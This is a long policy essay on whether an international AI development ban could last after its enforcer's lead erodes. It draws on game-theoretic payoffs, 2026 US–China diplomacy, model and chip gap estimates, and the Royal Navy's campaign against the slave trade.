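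Suppose that the rival's tools improve until both states gain 20 from the ban. The ban is then worth the full 20 to the rival, whatever its k. An enforcer with a k of 2 valued the ban at 50 while it was ahead (its own gain of 30, plus twice the gap of 10), but values it at 20 once the lead is gone. So if states care a lot about relative gains, the loss of the lead might make the ban more acceptable to the states that were catching up, while the enforcer might lose interest.

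People in both countries already talk about AI agreements in these terms. McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, warned that if the United States accepted limits on its AI industry, others would use the time to catch up or race ahead. In September 2026, according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*, the Chinese state-backed newspaper Global Times wrote that Amodei's warnings about AI risk were really meant to curb China's development and preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony".

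Grieco's objection has limits. Snidal replied in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) that relative gains matter much less when more than two states are involved, because a state that refuses a deal with one partner may fall behind all the others. His argument would weaken the objection if many states could build advanced AI, but less so if only two could. Relative gains would also matter little to a government that thought superintelligence would probably kill everyone, since it would rather fall behind in narrow AI tools than risk building superintelligence.

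### What a good compliance record would prove

Political scientists disagree about how much it would prove about an AI ban's ability to last if states kept obeying the ban as its enforcer declined.

The lawyers Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued in *On Compliance* (1993) that states generally keep their treaties and that deliberate cheating is fairly rare. They attributed most violations to vague wording, to governments lacking the means to do what they promised, or to the time new rules take to have an effect. They therefore recommended reporting, help with compliance and dispute settlement. They thought sanctions were costly and seldom used.

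In *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* (1996), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom accepted that most states comply with most treaties, but argued that states mostly sign treaties that ask for little more than they would have done anyway. Similarly, drivers would almost always obey a speed limit of 200 kilometres an hour, because most cars cannot go that fast. Downs and his colleagues defined a treaty's depth as the difference between what it requires and what a state would have done without it. The deeper a treaty is, the more a state can gain by cheating, and the stronger the punishment needed to prevent it.

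An AI ban would constrain some members more than others. Most countries have no prospect of training a frontier model, so their compliance would be almost no evidence that the ban was restraining anyone. Compliance by the United States or China would be much better evidence. The ban would also constrain a state more as it caught up, even if the treaty's text stayed the same. In the first years it would forbid something the state could not do anyway, and later something it could do within months. The state's early compliance would therefore be weak evidence of how it would behave once it was tempted to break the ban.

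Chayes and Chayes may still be right about many violations. A laboratory could misjudge whether its system needs a license, and a poor country might lack the staff to register its chips. Help and clear procedures would deal with such cases better than sanctions, and neither requires a lead in AI. But a government that secretly trained a superintelligence would be breaking the ban deliberately. Downs and his colleagues have the stronger argument about that violation, unless the government had its own reasons not to build one.

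### A calculation with invented numbers

Whether a government has such reasons depends mostly on how dangerous it thinks superintelligence is. The following example shows why. Its numbers are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

Suppose complying with the ban is worth 20 to a state, which gets the benefits of narrow tools and a world without superintelligence. If it builds superintelligence in secret and all goes well, it gets 100. If the project ends in disaster, it loses 200. The government puts the chance of disaster at p and the chance that others catch it before it finishes at d. If they catch it, they stop the project and impose penalties, and the state loses 50.

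If p = 0.1, building without getting caught is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200, or 70 on average. With a chance d of getting caught, the value falls to 70(1 − d) − 50d, or 70 − 120d. Complying is worth 20, so a government that sees a 10 per cent chance of disaster complies only if it expects the chance of getting caught to be at least 50/120, or about 42 per cent.

| Chance of disaster, as the government sees it | Average value of building if nobody catches it | Chance of getting caught needed for compliance |
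|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 53% |
| 5% | 85 | 48% |
| 10% | 70 | 42% |
| 20% | 40 | 22% |
| 25% | 25 | 7% |
| 30% | 10 | none |

If the chance is above about 27 per cent, the state prefers to comply even if nobody is watching. The ban is then self-enforcing for that state, so it would still comply if the enforcer lost its lead.

An enforcer that lost its power to punish would also need much better detection. If the other members could still stop a project at p = 0.1 but could impose no further penalty, a state that got caught would end up with a payoff of zero instead of −50. The members would then have to catch violators 71 per cent of the time instead of 42.

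The thresholds depend heavily on the stakes. If disaster means human extinction, a government might put the loss at 2,000 instead of 200, and a 4 per cent chance of disaster would then be enough to make it comply even when nobody was watching. If it valued success at 1,000 instead of 100, with the loss still at 200, it would build in secret unless the chance of disaster was above about 82 per cent. People who agree that superintelligence is dangerous can therefore disagree about whether states would obey a ban without enforcement, because they value success differently.

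Whether a government complies depends on how dangerous it believes advanced AI is, and it may be wrong. A ban also depends on the least worried of the governments able to build advanced AI. If four of them put the chance of disaster at 40 per cent and a fifth puts it at 10, the four will comply willingly, but the fifth will comply only if it fears getting caught. The more states that can build it, the more likely it is that at least one will be optimistic. Governments may also make an exception for themselves because they trust their own engineers to be more careful than everyone else's.

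### If a rival is building anyway

The example so far assumes that nobody else builds advanced AI. Suppose instead that there are two states, neither of which can detect or punish the other's violations, and that both put the chance of disaster at 30 per cent. Each would comply if it were sure that the other would too.

If the rival builds and the state does not, there is a 30 per cent chance of a disaster, which has a payoff of −200 for the state. Otherwise the rival wins, and suppose that the state's payoff is then −100. The state's average payoff is −130. If both build, the risk of disaster is the same, but if there is no disaster the state is equally likely to win the race, with a payoff of 100, or lose it, so its average payoff is −60.

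| | Rival complies | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **State complies** | 20 | −130 |
| **State builds** | 10 | −60 |

Each state does best when both comply, but if one is going to build, the other is better off building too. Game theorists call this an assurance problem, because both states want the same outcome but each needs confidence that the other will comply. In this example, a state complies if it thinks there is at most a one in eight chance that its rival is secretly building. Above that, it builds too, although it would prefer that neither did. If both states put the danger at 50 per cent, each complies as long as it thinks the chance that its rival is building is no more than 58 per cent.

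With the danger at 10 per cent, a state whose rival complies gets 70 by building and 20 by complying. If its rival builds, it gets −20 by building and −110 by complying. Each state therefore does better by building whatever its rival does, yet both end up at −20 when they could each have had 20. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard model of a situation in which reassurance alone is useless and only the prospect of later retaliation can make the parties comply.

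Inspections would help whether governments think the danger is low or high, but for different reasons. If they think it is low, inspections work by making it likely that a cheat gets caught and punished, so they are only as effective as the punishment. If they think it is high, inspections work by showing each side that the other is not building advanced AI, which would help even if nobody could punish anyone. A ban among states that fear the technology could therefore survive after its enforcer lost the power to punish, as long as members could still inspect one another's data centres.

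### Suicide race or prize

In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark argues in effect that the danger is close to certain. He distinguishes an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser, from a "suicide race", in which both sides lose massively if either finishes. He thinks a race to AGI is a suicide race because companies are closer to building AGI than anyone is to knowing how to control it. Researchers have mostly trained language models not to produce harmful text, which does not show that the models lack harmful goals. He also expects the first AGI to combine language models with memory, databases and other tools, and thinks research on controlling such hybrids has barely begun.

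Tegmark makes a second claim that supports his conclusion as much as the first. He thinks AGI would currently add little to what controllable tools can deliver, so waiting another couple of decades would be worth it. In the example, success might be worth 30 instead of 100, while complying is worth 20. A 4 per cent chance of disaster would then be enough to make a state comply without enforcement. A government less pessimistic than Tegmark about control could still agree with him about the ban if it accepted that narrow tools provide most of the benefits.

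If Tegmark is right about the danger, though, staying out of the race does not make a state safe, because its rival's project could destroy it anyway. He borrows a line from the film *WarGames*, that "the only winning move is not to play". One reader replied under the essay that the winning move is agreement, which is different from not playing. A government that accepted Tegmark's view would not want to build advanced AI, but it would badly want to stop others and would still need a way to do so.

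Racing might also make disaster more likely, since both sides would cut corners. In the two-state example, a state whose rival was building would stay out only if joining raised the chance of disaster from 30 per cent to more than 65. A rise that large is possible, but a government would need to be quite sure of it before letting a rival build alone.

Others think the prize justifies the risk. Amodei's plan for a coalition of democracies was the most developed version of this view in 2024. *The Hopium Wars* concedes that the plan's supporters also believe smarter-than-human systems could take over, and differ from Tegmark only in expecting to keep control. They also fear what happens if they lose the race. Another reader of the essay thought the central disagreement was whether loss of control is more likely and more dangerous than near-permanent authoritarian rule. Someone who thinks a rival's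 victory would be nearly as bad as extinction has good reason to join a race they consider dangerous.

McBride and Thierer reject much of the fear about AI and consider talk of existential danger overblown. They add that only honest states would keep to a treaty, since states cheat when their security or prosperity is at stake. They cite the economist Tyler Cowen's view that if China and Russia do not plan to stop, the United States has no real choice but to stay ahead. Cowen's point is another instance of the assurance problem. It does not depend on how valuable superintelligence is, and evidence that a rival had really stopped would answer it.

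McBride and Thierer doubt that inspectors could get such evidence, because it would require deep access to models, data and code that no company or government would willingly give. This is a good objection to a treaty about how AI systems should behave, which is mostly what they had in mind, but a weaker one to the MIRI draft, which would rely largely on counting chips and checking how owners use them. Even that draft, however, would require developers to submit code and data for mid-sized training runs. McBride and Thierer also wrote in January 2025, well before the heads of leading AI companies began to call for a slowdown.

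### What Washington and Beijing said in late 2026

On 12 September 2026 Amodei asked AI companies to improve their models more slowly, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with him. Two days later the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that fear-mongering and "vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI, and called for its open and inclusive development, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). President Trump called the fears "a hoax" and said the United States must beat China, Mint reports. China's internet regulator, however, issued a new safety framework on the need to watch whether AI might move beyond human control.

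Later that month Trump and President Xi Jinping met at the White House and agreed to set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for alerting each other to serious AI incidents. The name is misleading, since Trump uses "super intelligence" for any AI, and the Chinese text of the agreement calls it an AI dialogue. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

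In a speech in New York on 10 November, the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings, and that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also said Americans should "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the countries, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. The dialogue contains no commitment to slow AI development, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). On 16 November the Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that two Chinese ministries objected.

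Three days after the new chip rules, Xi told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should work together to keep AI always under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump's language had changed since September. At a press conference in Washington on 20 November, he said that the trouble with super intelligence was that "it may be too super", and announced that he and Xi would adopt "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details. He also said at the press conference that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. Bessent told CNBC that day that the United States was ahead and had to stay ahead, and that its own laboratories were the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

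The most specific result was an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA, the American state broadcaster, notes that no written statement from the talks included it. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Downs and his colleagues would probably call this a shallow agreement. Commanders already want control of their weapons, so both countries could keep the promise for years without showing that they would give up something they wanted.

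None of this suggests that either government is close to holding the beliefs that would make a ban self-enforcing. Trump's remark about who wins implies that the winner would gain a great deal. Xi has spoken consistently about human control, but his government has also rejected calls to slow down, and a leader can want AI kept under control and still expect his own country to manage that. Public statements are an imperfect guide to what governments believe. Leaders may play down a danger to protect their negotiating position, and Roytburg (2026) reported in September, in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, that the talks had begun while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails.

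Beliefs also change when governments do. In late November Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, called for a ban on artificial superintelligence after Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that humanity might lose control of it, VOA reports. If politicians with her views came to power in Washington, the United States might comply with a ban that nobody enforced. But a ban that depended on those views would be at risk whenever a more optimistic government took office in Washington or Beijing.

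## How quickly would the enforcer's lead shrink?

The examples so far gave each government a fixed chance of getting caught. That chance would probably fall as the enforcer's lead shrank, so it matters whether other states would need months or decades to catch up. The time differs for AI models, the chips that run them, and the tools an enforcer would use to find and stop violators. The measurements are an imperfect guide to what would happen under a ban, because they all come from a race in which everybody is still building, and most of them compare the United States with China.

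### The lead in AI models

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, has measured how far open-weight models trail the frontier. Developers of these models publish the parameters, so anyone can download and run them. The best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, while the best American models are closed, meaning customers can use them only through the developer's servers. The open-weight lag is therefore a rough measure of how far China is behind, and it also applies to any other government able to download the models.

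From 1 January to 28 May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the leading model on Epoch AI's index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Epoch measured the lag for each day by finding the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average lag was six months when the open model had to score higher outright. Epoch's previous analysis, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average lag of three months. By this measure, open-weight models have stayed a few months behind a fast-moving leader for over three years without overtaking it.

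Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger than the published one. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers work harder at the public ones. The leading American companies also do not always release their best models. An enforcer could presumably use those models, so its real lead might be several months longer than the published figure.

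Other estimates from 2026 vary widely. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the leading American models on nine benchmarks. CAISI also thought the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that an independent index shows the gap holding fairly steady, and that CAISI probably has a political agenda. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at only 3 per cent, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. That figure compares scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on one benchmark, and does not show how many months of work would close the gap.

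By late November the lag seemed to be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reports an estimate of up to nine months. One cause was that American companies had made their models harder to distil. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a better one. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that in September three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of using distillation to extract capabilities from American models. Several of China's leading laboratories deny relying on it.

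For an enforcer, an AI model's skill at breaking into computer networks matters more than its average performance across many subjects. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), put the open-weight models' lag in cyber skills at four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI tested the models on 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and on attacks against several simulated networks. One of these attacks requires 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. On the short tasks, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models released four months before it. On the 32-step attack, it got as far as a model almost seven months older. AISI is less confident in the second comparison because it rests on only a few networks,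 all undefended.

Those comparisons matched open models with closed ones from February 2026 or earlier. In April, two American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had ever seen, and AISI did not claim that open models would soon repeat them. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, then tested a newer Chinese model, Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step attack on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. On 41 known flaws in the software behind Chrome, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, whereas the best models did so for 20 on average.

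Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it six and seven times. A state that wants to break into a poorly defended network can try ten times, so a follower may become dangerous well before its average performance matches the leader's. The difference in reliability would matter much more against a defender who notices the first failed attempt.

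Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, which fits these measurements. They expect that if the United States and China paused together, the next closest developer would take longer to catch up, probably a couple of years. So the joint enforcer that most proponents want would start with a longer lead in models than either country has over the other.

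### The lead in chips

A state that wants to make its own AI chips has to replace several foreign suppliers. Besides substitutes for Nvidia's designs, TSMC's factories and ASML's machines, it needs its own source of high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor quickly. The MIRI Technical Governance Team notes that two Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and one American company, Micron, dominate that market. Making enough processors would not be sufficient, because a shortage of memory can still hold up production.

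ASML has a monopoly in extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which uses light of very short wavelength to print the finest patterns on a chip. It relies on 5,100 suppliers, and each machine needs more than 100,000 components, according to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* by AI Futures Project and The Substrate. China finished a prototype in Shenzhen in early 2025, with help from former ASML engineers and parts from second-hand machines. The prototype produces EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government is aiming for working chips in 2028, though people close to the project think 2030 is more realistic, according to a Reuters investigation cited in Jacobs's *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*.

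In October 2026 the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex unveiled a separate EUV light source and promised to commercialise it in three to five years. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) reports an output of 15 watts, which is far too weak for commercial chipmaking. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that experts doubt China can build a viable machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspects that such announcements are partly meant to persuade America and its allies that export controls are pointless. The companies also have a reason to exaggerate, since prototypes attract funding.

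China is further along with deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which print coarser patterns. TrendForce (2026) reports that China has begun to mass-produce its own and plans to build about five this year. ASML makes about 130, according to *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026).

China's chip output is correspondingly small. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the country's main designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. That output depends on stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory. With Chinese memory alone, it could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. As the memory shortage eases, the weaker performance of each chip becomes the main constraint, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years through 2030.

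CFR, an American foreign policy think tank, reached a similar figure using a different method. Starting from double the highest public estimate for 2025, its analysis assumed that Huawei would make two million AI chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. It still projected that Huawei's computing power would fall relative to Nvidia's, from 5 per cent in 2025 to 2 per cent in 2027, because Nvidia was growing faster.

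SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, is more optimistic about China's factories. It estimates that SMIC, the country's leading chipmaker, could process 80,000 advanced wafers a month in 2027, up from 45,000 at the end of 2025. If SMIC used all its advanced capacity for Huawei's AI processors, it could make tens of millions a year. This is mostly compatible with Epoch AI's view, because a processor without fast memory is of little use for training large models. If SemiAnalysis is right, though, China's output could rise quickly once its memory makers caught up.

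Chinese companies have also got round the shortage by renting Nvidia chips in other Asian countries. Washington tightened the rules on this in November 2026. Tom's Hardware reports that Reuters has linked the new limits to a delay in releases by Zhipu, which develops the GLM models. The chip lead therefore depends partly on whether the United States keeps closing loopholes like this. If a government relaxed its export rules for a trade deal, a rival could gain chip capacity within months that it would otherwise need years to build.

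Under a ban the lead in chips might even grow for a while. The MIRI Technical Governance Team point out that chips wear out with use, so the stock of a state outside the agreement would shrink if it could not buy more. But the lead gives less protection if the compute limit is low, because a state with a hundredth of its rival's chips, too few to win an open race, still has far more than it needs to break the limit in secret. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT is about half as fast as an H100 on paper, so 2,000 of them could reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about twelve days. That is a tenth of one per cent of the two million chips that CFR's analysis assumed for 2026.

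### How better algorithms erode a compute limit

Developers keep getting more capability from the same training compute by improving model designs, training methods and data. A fixed limit on training compute therefore permits more capable models each year.

Estimates differ widely on how quickly the compute needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls. A common figure in 2024 was a factor of about 3 each year. In December 2025, Epoch AI put it at 6, while a MIRI researcher put it at 16 to 60.

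The table of models that Epoch AI published with its open-weight analysis shows why it is hard to estimate how fast the compute needed for a given level of performance is falling. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train. DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months later, took 3.3 × 10^24, which is 6.4 times less, or about 2.8 times less per year. The true rate must be higher because DeepSeek-V3 also scored higher. But developers also differ in how much compute they need at any given time. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 and Alibaba released a version of Qwen3 that scored within two points of it on about a hundredth of the compute, although the compute figure for Grok 4 is speculative. Measuring progress to a later Chinese model would therefore give a much higher rate starting from Grok 4 than from Qwen3.

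These rates determine how long a limit lasts. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor r each year, a hundredfold fall takes log(100)/log(r) years. The MIRI draft would prohibit anything above 10^24 FLOP and leave anything below 10^22 unmonitored, so a hundredfold fall would bring an ability from the edge of the prohibited range to the edge of the unmonitored one. A thousandfold fall would bring an ability from Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP down to MIRI's limit.

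| Fall in compute needed each year | Years until 10^22 FLOP does what 10^24 does today | Years until 10^24 FLOP does what 10^27 does today |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 6 times | 2.6 | 3.9 |
| 16 times | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| 60 times | 1.1 | 1.7 |

After 4.2 years at the slowest of these rates, sixteen H100 chips in an office could train, in about a week, a model that today requires the largest legal training run. That would not be a disaster in itself, since a model at today's limit is nowhere near superintelligence. But if superintelligence would take 10^27 FLOP with today's methods, it would come within the unmonitored range after 10.5 years if the compute required fell by a factor of 3 each year, and after less than three years if it fell by a factor of 60.

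However, these rates come from a period of unrestricted research and rapidly growing computing power, and a ban would interfere with both. The MIRI draft's restrictions on research would slow the search for better training methods. The limit would also rule out the large experiments researchers need to find out which ideas still work at scale. Followers who had been learning from the outputs of ever better American models would have no new models to learn from.

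Some progress would continue despite a ban. Researchers could still develop methods published before the ban but not yet fully exploited. A licensed project on drug discovery might find a training trick that also worked for general models. States outside the agreement could do their own research, though the MIRI Technical Governance Team think that a rogue state with few chips would need many years to offset the coalition's compute advantage through such research.

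The rate under a ban would probably be lower than any in the table, but it would have to be much lower for the limit to last. If it fell to 1.5 times a year, the hundredfold fall would take about eleven years. For a limit to hold for twenty years without revision, the rate would have to stay below about 1.26 times a year, far slower than any recent estimate. Lowering the limit would help only if inspectors could enforce the new one.

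### What happens when the leader stops

In an open race, a follower can stay six months behind for years because the leader keeps advancing. Suppose a ban holds the leader at its present level and lets others advance to that level. A follower six months behind would catch up in six months at its old pace, or in a year if it had relied on copying and now moves at half the speed. Either way, it can close the gap without breaking the ban.

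The level of the cap matters considerably. Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP is above every training run in Epoch AI's table, so the United States and China could both keep building larger models until they reached it. The United States would probably reach it first and stop there. On the figures above, China might need some years to get enough chips for such a run, but after that the two countries would have much the same general models.

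Because MIRI's limit is below today's frontier, the leader would keep models that a follower could not legally build, such as GPT-5, which took perhaps 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The gap in general models might therefore stay the same at first. A follower could build an equivalent of GPT-5 within the limit once methods had become 66 times as efficient. That would take 3.8 years if efficiency tripled each year, or 2.3 years if it grew sixfold each year.

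In practice this head start would be small. China has its own models from before any ban, and in January 2026 its Kimi K2.5 scored within two points of GPT-5 on less than a tenth of the compute. Developers cannot recall open-weight models, so every government would begin the ban with all the models published by then. These models are also cheap to use. AISI estimated that one long attack on its simulated network cost about $85 with a leading American model from earlier in the year and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far.

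The incentives for joining the ban would also narrow the gap. The MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes attracting members by offering them supervised use of the coalition's computing clusters and safe AI applications, which would give countries behind the enforcer some of what they lack.

An enforcer could stay ahead only by improving the tools that the ban exempts. With more chips than its rivals, it could run more copies of the same permitted model and search more satellite images each day. Inspections would also give it records of what real and disguised data centres look like, which it could use to train its software and nobody else would have. A rival could not easily make up for lacking those records with better engineering. But the enforcer would also want broad exemptions, particularly for cyber tools, and every state could use them.

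### Finding sites and hiding them

No public test measures the leads that matter most for enforcement, such as a lead in finding hidden data centres from their heat, power use or purchases. Researchers publish scores for coding, mathematics and cyber attacks, but AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results. Without direct tests, people can only argue about whether the spread of good tools would help detection or concealment more.

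Suppose a country has 10,000 buildings that use enough electricity to hold an illegal cluster, and one of them contains one. Software that flags 90 per cent of buildings with a cluster and 1 per cent of those without would produce about 100 false alarms, and would probably flag the right building too. If better software cut the false alarm rate to 0.1 per cent, inspectors would have only about ten wrong addresses to visit. But a violator with similar software could test its disguise against it before the enforcer looked. If the violator reduced its chance of being flagged to 30 per cent, inspectors would probably miss it, even with fewer false alarms.

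However, the violator has to hide its electricity use, heat, chip purchases and staff as well as its building. If each of these four traces could independently expose it with a 30 per cent chance, the overall chance of detection would be 76 per cent. The enforcer can also store old satellite images and trade records and search them again later with better software, so the violator's disguise has to withstand future methods of detection as well as current ones.

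Better algorithms would remove some of these traces. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, an illegal run that needs 10,000 chips today would need 100 after 4.2 years. Scher and colleagues' estimates imply that the smaller site would be much harder to find. A hundred chips use little more electricity than many ordinary businesses, and someone could buy them in small lots. If power and heat no longer revealed the site, the chance of detection in the example would fall from 76 to 51 per cent.

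Large sites would therefore probably remain easier to find than to hide, even if everybody had the same tools. The spread of those tools would do more to help people hide small sites than to help others find them, and better algorithms would allow small sites to do work that once required large ones.

The enforcer's ability to sabotage AI projects through their computers might be the first of its advantages to disappear. The most capable cyber tools today are general models such as Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, whose skill at breaking into networks came along with their skill at programming and long tasks. A ban would let the enforcer keep these models but not build their successors, while rivals could use permitted tools to find and repair flaws in their own networks. The enforcer could replace its general models with specialised ones, but nobody has shown that a narrow system could do the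 job as well.

### Losing the lead and losing control

A state can enforce the ban as long as it can find even the smallest dangerous computing cluster and stop whoever is running it. Its ability to do this can change independently of its technological lead.

China could fully match the United States in AI models and image analysis by 2028 and still be unable to make enough advanced chips for a very large training run. If superintelligence required such a run, the United States could continue to enforce the ban by restricting China's chip supply, and through sanctions and other means that do not depend on AI. Based on the figures above, the US lead in models could disappear within a year or two of a freeze, while its lead in chips would probably last into the 2030s.

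The enforcer could also lose the ability to enforce the ban while keeping its lead. If better algorithms made it possible to train a superintelligence on a few dozen chips, an enforcer ahead of everyone in models, chips and image analysis might still be unable to tell which of many thousands of buildings to search. Other states could then break the ban without catching up, because they would need only enough chips to fill a room, which most of them already have.

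## Have bans enforced by a dominant power outlived its dominance?

Britain spent sixty years using the world's strongest navy to suppress the Atlantic slave trade. The United States has tried to stop the spread of nuclear weapons since 1945, when it was the only country that had any. Britain no longer has the strongest navy, and America's nuclear monopoly ended in 1949, yet nobody has revived the Atlantic slave trade and only nine states have nuclear weapons. These are probably the closest precedents for an AI ban that outlasts its enforcer's lead. Because both bans survived, they can help explain what keeps a ban going, but we can't use them to estimate how often bans fail.

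### Britain and the Atlantic slave trade

Britain gave up a business it dominated when Parliament banned the slave trade in 1807. British ships had carried 52 per cent of the slaves taken across the Atlantic between 1791 and 1805, and British colonies produced 55 per cent of the world's sugar, according to Kaufmann and Pape's *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999). Abolitionists expected other countries to follow Britain's example. Between 1815 and 1826, France, Spain, Portugal and Brazil agreed in principle to end the trade, but they did little to stop it.

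The Royal Navy was strong enough to stop any slave ship it met. In peacetime, though, it had no right to search another country's merchant ships, so Britain had to negotiate treaties with one government after another. British diplomats asked for a mutual right of search, joint courts to try captured crews, and the power to seize ships fitted out for slaves but carrying none. If a government refused, slave traders could switch to its flag. Many chose the American flag. The United States had banned slave imports in 1808, but it did almost nothing to stop slave traders from using its flag until 1862.

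Britain kept fewer than ten ships on patrol off West Africa before 1835, and about thirty from 1844 to the early 1850s. According to Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025), more than 14 per cent of the navy's fleet was on anti-slavery duty at the peak, and the whole campaign captured some 1,600 ships and freed 150,000 people. But traders shipped an average of 525,000 slaves per decade between 1811 and 1850, so the patrols freed at most about 7 per cent of them. In the late 1840s the trade was again close to its record, at more than 78,000 people a year. Britain was largely responsible, because in 1846 it had stopped taxing foreign sugar more heavily than its own, which raised demand for slaves in Brazil and Cuba.

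Coercing governments worked much better than chasing ships. Brazil had outlawed slave imports in 1831, but its officials rarely enforced the law. In 1845 the British Parliament authorised the navy to search Brazilian ships without Brazil's consent. In June 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships and onshore slave depots. By September Brazil had committed to ending the trade, and this time it enforced its own ban. Some historians give more weight to Brazil's own motives, such as the fear of slave revolts. Either way, the effect was large, since nearly 80 per cent of Atlantic slave voyages at the time sailed under Brazilian or Portuguese flags.

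Britain could not do the same in Cuba, a Spanish colony, because the United States objected. When British ships began to act against slavers in Cuban waters in 1858, the United States reacted so harshly that Britain withdrew, fearing that the Americans might seize the island. In 1862 Abraham Lincoln's government, by then at war with the slave-owning South, agreed to mutual search of ships, and Cuba banned further imports of slaves in 1867. So even at the height of its naval power, Britain needed the consent of a rising rival to end the slave trade.

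Kaufmann and Pape attribute about 80 per cent of the slave trade's elimination to British efforts. They estimate that about 5,000 Britons died in the campaign, mostly from disease, and that it cost Britain 1.8 per cent of national income a year for sixty years. Ships, courts and diplomacy accounted for only 0.05 percentage points of that. Most of the rest came from Britain's own withdrawal from the slave trade, through lost commerce and more expensive sugar. British West Indian sugar output fell by nearly 25 per cent in the 35 years after 1807, while output in competing slave economies more than tripled. Inspectors might likewise cost the enforcer of an AI ban far less than the loss of products its own companies could no longer build.

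Naval supremacy gave Britain the means to pay this price but no obvious reason to do so. Kaufmann and Pape find the reason in domestic politics. The most committed abolitionists were Dissenters, Protestants outside the Church of England, who saw slavery as part of a corruption at home that endangered the nation's soul. After the electoral reform of 1832, they made up about a fifth of the voters. The gap in votes between the two main parties was usually smaller than that, so neither could safely abandon the campaign. In 1850, Parliament defeated the last serious attempt to withdraw the African squadron.

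### Why nobody brought the trade back

British naval supremacy outlasted the Atlantic slave trade by about half a century. Britain accepted equality with the United States in battleships only in 1922, and the American navy grew far larger during the Second World War. By then there was almost nothing left to enforce in the Atlantic. Slavery had ended in the United States in 1865, in Cuba in 1886 and in Brazil in 1888, so slave traders could no longer sell captives legally anywhere in the Americas.

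The slave trade survived where British pressure was weak and there were still buyers, as in Cuba until the 1860s. It did not return after the buyers had gone, even though the West Africa Squadron had stopped operating in 1869. British force therefore probably did most to end the trade, and abolition in the importing countries probably did most to keep it from returning. Because demand ended before British dominance did, nobody knows whether the ban would have held if British power had collapsed in 1855, when slavery was still legal in Brazil, Cuba and the American South.

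Planters still wanted cheap labour after the slave trade ended. Many turned to indentured workers from India and China, who signed fixed-term contracts and often endured brutal conditions. This substitute must have made the ban easier to accept. Narrow AI tools might do the same for an AI ban, if Tegmark is right that they can deliver most of what people want from AGI.

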